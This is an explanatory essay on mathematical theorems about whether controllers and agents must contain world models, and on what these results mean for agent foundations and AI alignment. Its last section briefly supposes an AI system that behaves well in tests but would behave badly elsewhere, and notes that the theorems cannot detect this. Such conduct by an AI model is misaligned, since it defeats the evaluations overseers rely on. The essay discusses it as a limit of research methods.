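In Thobani's example, the bicycle crosses ground on which each rise is half the previous one, until the rises are so small that the ground is level. If the first rise is 0.4, the height goes from 0 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and then 0.75, where it stays. The environment is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame and the controller is the spring. Each height compresses the spring to a different length, so the spring's states match the ground's one to one. On level ground the force on the spring stops changing, which counts as zero error. The spring meets all the assumptions of Wonham's internal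 model principle, and by that standard it contains a model of the ground.

Thobani gives two reasons for denying that it does. The spring doesn't use its length to predict anything, since the match is only a by-product of the ground pushing on it. It also can't run offline. If we lifted the bicycle off the ground, the spring would carry no information about the path ahead.

A defender of the principle could require that the environment stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani answers with a rock that contains a natural clock, such as a regular pattern of radiation, on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock up the beach, while a low one drags it to the seabed. No later wave moves the rock. We can work out the height of the current wave from the rock's location and clock, so we can sort the rock's states into two groups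 that alternate in step with the waves.

Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to predict the waves, because recognising the groups would take an infinite list of clock states. That is unconvincing for this rock, since knowing whether the clock's count was odd or even would be enough. But the rock itself still does not use the match. For Thobani, a real model makes predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and these predictions help to explain the agent's success. A real model may also have to run offline to some degree.

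Much of Thobani's objection also applies to Virgo and colleagues' theorem, though they don't discuss Thobani's paper. On level ground, the heights and their matching spring lengths form a regulating set, so an observer can interpret the spring as being certain of the ground's height. The theorem doesn't require a model that runs offline either. The rock is different only because it has no task. If an observer gave it the task of staying on the beach, it would be the same kind of case as a doorstop.

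The theorem partly meets Thobani's demand that a model help explain success, because the actions have to make sense given the beliefs. A thermostat with the belief {19, 20, 21} can safely heat for another step, since the temperature can't rise above 22. But this explanation is circular, because the observer has to find R before finding the belief, and finding R already means knowing that the thermostat succeeds.

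Thobani lists three responses to a triviality argument: find a better definition of the concept, abandon it, or accept that it applies far more widely than people thought. Virgo and colleagues in effect take the third. They can do so because they don't claim to have discovered anything inside the regulator. The theorem doesn't give psychologists evidence that brains contain usable representations.

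### What the observer contributes

On Virgo and colleagues' account, the observer chooses where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and how it is supposed to do it. For a robot, the goal may come from the designer's specification. For an organism, it may be a useful fiction that stands for what a biologist knows about the organism's evolutionary history. But the dynamics limit which interpretations are consistent. For example, an observer who takes the real room as the thermostat's model could not interpret the thermostat above as successfully keeping the temperature between 25 and 28 degrees.

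J. Mark Bishop and S. J. Nasuto make a similar claim about computation in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that the physical facts alone do not determine where a system's boundaries lie, what counts as one of its states or how those states map onto a computation, so an observer has to choose.

The theorem belongs to a line of work that aims to make the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" mathematically precise. To take this stance is to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternative is the physical stance, which relies on the laws that govern the system's parts. For Dennett, the question is whether the intentional stance improves our predictions. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo replaced this with the question of whether the system's dynamics are consistent with a reading in terms of beliefs and goals. (A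 POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state of the world.)

Consistency is easier to define exactly than predictive value, but also easier to achieve. Virgo and colleagues suggest that numerical measures might rank one interpretation above another, or that biology might settle the choice, for example by taking an organism's good set to be the states in which it still exists. Interpretations can also be ranked by Dennett's original question of whether attributing beliefs to a system helps predict what it will do. Attributing beliefs to a doorstop adds nothing to a prediction based on its weight and friction, but a detective's next visit is hard to predict without knowing whom the detective suspects.

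## What do these results offer the theory of agents and AI alignment?

Baltieri's interest in these theorems comes from the question of what makes something an agent. According to *Manuel Baltieri*, a profile on the research fundraising site Manifund, Baltieri's working hypothesis is that an autonomous system is an agent only if it models relevant parts of its environment while interacting with it. ("Autonomous" is used here in its everyday sense, not to mean running without input.) The hypothesis assumes there is a principled way to separate the agent from its environment, and Baltieri treats where that boundary comes from as an open problem.

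If having a model means what it does in Virgo and colleagues' theorem, the hypothesis excludes very little, because every good regulator, including a doorstop, has a model. To distinguish agents from doorstops, Baltieri would need a definition under which some successful regulators have no model.

### The 2023 talks

Baltieri had already presented these ideas to alignment researchers in March 2023, at the Japan AI Alignment Conference, in *A relational theory of agency (and goals?)* (2023). The talk listed the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle among the results behind the claim that anything that controls variables against disturbances must have a model. But Baltieri warned that "Models should not be taken for granted, yet". One reason was that the framework seemed to be open-loop, a "HUGE assumption" that had made Baltieri question all of it. The final slides listed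 next steps that included letting the agent act and adding goals, and the theorem of August 2025 includes both.

Later that year, in *The free energy principle and the internal model principle* (Oxford, 2023), Baltieri described the internal model principle as a "mini" free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed the free energy principle, which holds that anything that persists as a distinct thing behaves as if it were minimising free energy, a measure of how poorly an implicit model predicts what the thing senses. The thing's internal states, which interact with the outside only through a boundary called a Markov blanket, then appear to perform approximate Bayesian inference about external states.

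The free energy principle and the internal model principle reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. As Baltieri summarised it, the free energy principle requires random dynamics and a single long-run probability distribution over states, while the internal model principle requires neither. Baltieri planned to get from the internal model principle to Bayesian inference using possibilistic beliefs, which the March 2025 paper did. The next step was to recover the free energy principle from a more abstract version of the internal model principle. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether their theorem has any precise relation to the free energy principle.

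Baltieri thought such principles were useful to alignment for questions that arise before anyone can assume that a system is an agent. These include whether a non-agent can become an agent over time, whether parts that are not agents can combine to form one, and how agents develop goals of their own.

### Selection theorems

Alignment researchers can observe what a trained AI system does much more easily than they can tell how it works inside. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, would therefore like selection theorems, under which systems selected for certain behaviour must have a certain internal structure. They usually have in mind a world model, a search process that uses it to choose actions, and some representation of values. With such a theorem, good performance across many environments would be evidence that a system has these parts, even before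 anyone had found them. The theorem would have to restrict which systems it covers, since a giant lookup table with the best move for every situation would perform well without any of these parts.

Harwood and other fellows at Dovetail, an agent foundations research group, examined whether the internal model principle could serve as a selection theorem. Harwood accepts the proof and likes that the model reproduces how the environment changes, which the 1970 theorem does not cover. But Harwood concludes that the principle's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for agent-like behaviour.

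One problem is that the match between controller and environment is only a correlation. Two accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, satisfy the conditions, so each counts as a model of the other. If someone smashes the Brighton clock, the Aberystwyth clock carries on as before. We expect an agent's world model to change when the world does, but a controller that runs without input cannot respond to changes. It would also soon lose track of an environment with any randomness.

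The internal model principle also leaves out most of what an agent does. An agent steers the world from bad states to good ones, so it needs to model the bad ones too. The principle describes only a system that is already in its target states. It includes no degrees of success, and it doesn't require the controller to affect anything. Jose Faustino, another of the fellows, adds that the conditions uniquely determine the controller's dynamics, so there are no alternative policies to compare by performance.

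The August 2025 theorem fixes some of these defects, because its agents act and respond to sensor readings. But it doesn't distinguish degrees of success or constrain an agent's internal structure, so it is not a selection theorem either.

### Many possible goals and a limited memory

Wentworth's 2021 repair of the good regulator theorem does constrain the regulator's structure. The regulator first receives data X about the state S of a system and stores a summary M. It then receives Y, which determines the task, and chooses its action from M and Y alone.

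Wentworth assumes that the regulator maximises expected utility and that M contains no more information than this requires. The tasks must also vary enough that, whenever two values of X imply different probabilities for S, at least one task requires different actions for those values. Under these conditions, M is equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the states of S after seeing X.

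The regulator would act wrongly in some task if M merged two values of X that implied different probabilities. M would also store useless information if it distinguished two values that implied the same probabilities.

Suppose a hiker reads a detailed weather report and can write one short note before leaving home. The note needs just one word if the only later decision is whether to put on a raincoat, but it has to record the probability of rain if the hiker might have to accept or refuse a bet on rain at any odds. In a trained neural network, X could be the training data, M the network's weights and Y a new input.

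Real systems don't meet Wentworth's strict conditions, since they are neither perfectly optimal nor perfectly efficient with memory. The theorem also doesn't specify the encoding, so a researcher who found M would still need to work out which stored value stood for which probabilities.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the requirement of perfect performance. Their environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe and reach all of them. The probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action are fixed. The agent's policy is a rule that gives an action for each history and goal. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the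 best achievable chance.

Richens and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, prove that anyone who has the policy can calculate an estimate of each transition probability p, with an error of at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If p = 0.5 and the agent always achieves the best possible chance of success, the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.01 when n is 5,001. If the agent achieves only half the best possible chance, the bound for n = 51 rises to about 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

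The method offers the agent choices whose best option depends on p. Suppose p is the probability that pressing a button opens a door. We give the agent the goal of pressing the button 100 times and let it choose whether success means the door opening at most k times or more than k times. If p is 0.7, a perfect agent chooses "more than k" when k is below 70 and "at most k" when k is 70 or higher, so we can infer p from the value of k at which it switches.

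An agent with only immediate goals does not need such a model. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach in one step, no procedure can recover even partial information about the transition probabilities from its policy.

They also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal length tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model's average error still fell as the agents mastered longer goals, at about the rate expected from the theorem.

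### Interpretation and recovery

With this result, an observer who doesn't know the environment's probabilities can learn them from a competent agent's policy, and so recover a model from the agent. Virgo and colleagues' theorem only lets an observer interpret the agent as having a model, and to apply it the observer must already know how the environment behaves.

Richens and colleagues make a related point about Leonard Savage's theorem, by which an observer can assign beliefs and utilities to anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms. The observer might be able to assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, but acting at random requires no knowledge of the world. They criticise the 1970 theorem on similar grounds, because a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

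Recovery requires an agent that can take on many goals, which rules out an ordinary thermostat. It shows only that the policy contains the information, which the agent might never use to plan.

Richens and colleagues suggest that researchers could extract world models from capable agents and use them to check whether plans are safe, even without access to the agents' weights. The number of test goals required could be a serious obstacle. Aran Nayebi, in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, puts it on the order of n times the number of actions times the square of the number of states. For 20 states, five actions and n = 50, that is about 100,000, and a realistic environment has far more than 20 states.

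### Agents that see only part of their environment

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it cannot observe everything. In March 2026, Nayebi answered this by considering an agent that bets, after some history of actions and observations, on whether a given sequence of actions will produce a given result. The agent's regret is the fraction by which its chance of winning falls short of the best achievable chance. Nayebi assumes only that regret is low on average and allows the agent to act at random.

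Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. In one, turning left leads to the exit nine times in ten, and in the other, one time in ten. The robot has to bet on whether a left turn will lead to the exit. The right bet wins with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, so a wrong bet has a regret of 1 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.89. A robot whose memory doesn't record which corridor it entered must bet the same way in both, so its regret averages 0.44 however it bets. Any robot with a lower average must have a memory that distinguishes the corridors.

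This establishes that the memory is necessary, but not what it contains. The right bet is the same whether the chance of success is 60% or 90%, so we cannot infer the probability from simple bets. Nayebi shows that we can infer it by asking the agent to choose between the bet and lotteries with various known chances of winning.

The internal structure an agent must have depends on the tasks it is tested on. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. A doorstop, for example, has one task, and the same behaviour always succeeds at it, so it doesn't need to distinguish anything.

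Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, reach a similar conclusion for agents that work in several environments without knowing which one they are in. If near-optimal behaviour leads through the same state in two environments but requires clearly different actions there, the agent's memory must differ between them. To recover how each environment responds to actions, they must also assume that the memory contains enough information to predict success at goals that test single steps. An agent can therefore recognise its environment without a full model of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends Richens and colleagues' result, though Nayebi notes that the goals must still be fully observed.

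### A model as shared information

Ruffini looks for evidence of a model in a single run, without giving the regulator many goals. Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as computer programs and compares the world's output with the regulator on and off. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. The regulator is good if it makes the output simpler, so that the gap

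Δ = K(output with R off) − K(output with R on)

is positive. The regulator contains a model if it shares information with the world, meaning that describing the two together takes fewer bits than describing them separately:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R) > 0.

Ruffini assumes that shorter programs are more probable in advance and proves that, given the output, any particular pair has probability at most C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ), where C is a constant. Ruffini concludes that when the gap Δ is large, a regulator that shares little information with W is exponentially unlikely.

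That conclusion seems too strong. Consider a noisy machine that falls silent when it receives a constant signal. A regulator that sends the signal creates a very large gap, but its program is only a few bits long, so it can share only a few bits with the machine. Ruffini also gives a sharper bound with an extra factor of 2^(−K(R)). Since the regulator R cannot share much more information than it contains, this factor cancels the apparent advantage of sharing more. The narrower conclusion that does hold is that among pairs with equally complex worlds and equally complex regulators, each additional shared bit roughly doubles the odds.

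K also cannot be computed exactly, so in practice one would have to estimate it with a compression program. Like the entropy criterion of 1970, this measure gives a good score to an output that is simple but bad.

### What is a world model a model of?

In August 2026, Baltieri, Filippo Torresan, Yivan Zhang, Alexander Boyd and Fernando Rosas distinguished three kinds of world model. A model of the environment predicts observations from actions, and a model of the agent predicts actions from observations. A joint model predicts the actions and observations that occur when the agent and environment interact. They built the smallest possible model of each kind by treating histories that lead to the same predictions as the same state.

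Their example is an environment with one hidden bit. One action resets the bit by a fair coin toss and the other holds it fixed. After either action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the bit. If the reading is wrong one time in five, each reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four. Someone who kept holding the bit and reading 1 could reach odds of 4, 16, 64, 256 and so on. Each gives a different prediction, so the full model of the environment has infinitely many states.

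The agent in the example never holds the bit more than twice before resetting it, so most of those states never arise, and the joint model has only five. Baltieri and colleagues also construct a model of the environment restricted to the actions the agent takes. This model has six states, five for ordinary predictions and one for "the agent never does this". They prove that the joint model always determines the restricted one.

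Baltieri and colleagues suggest using their results in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI systems. Researchers already look for patterns in neural networks that correspond to beliefs about the environment. Baltieri and colleagues argue that researchers should first ask what a pattern is a model of, and that they could also look for a network's beliefs about itself or its interaction with the environment. A compact model inside a network might predict events well while the network behaves as usual, but be no use for predicting what would happen if the network took actions it never normally takes. The proposal is still theoretical, and Baltieri and colleagues leave its application to trained systems for future work.

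### What alignment researchers cannot infer from the 2025 theorems

If an alignment researcher applies Virgo and colleagues' theorem to an AI system that succeeds at some task, the theorem gives a belief for each state of the whole system. In a neural network, that state includes everything the network carries from one step to the next. The theorem does not identify a particular layer or group of neurons that stores the belief, and there may not be one.

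The researcher also can't conclude that the system has an accurate model of the world. As with the thermostat, the beliefs may be false if the system starts outside the chosen regulating set, and may be trivial even when true. Baltieri and colleagues' theorem on the internal model principle may not apply to an AI system that keeps responding to new input.

The most serious gap for alignment is that the researcher, not the theorem, supplies the goal. Suppose an AI system behaves well in tests but would behave badly anywhere else. If the tests never end, its behaviour fits both the goal of behaving well and the goal of behaving well only in tests. The same regulating set lies inside the good set for each goal, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

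Richens and colleagues' method doesn't fill this gap, because it takes the agent's goals as given and works out the environment. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers an agent's goals from its behaviour and a model of the environment. But as Richens and colleagues note, it can fully determine the goals only if we know how the agent would behave in several different environments.
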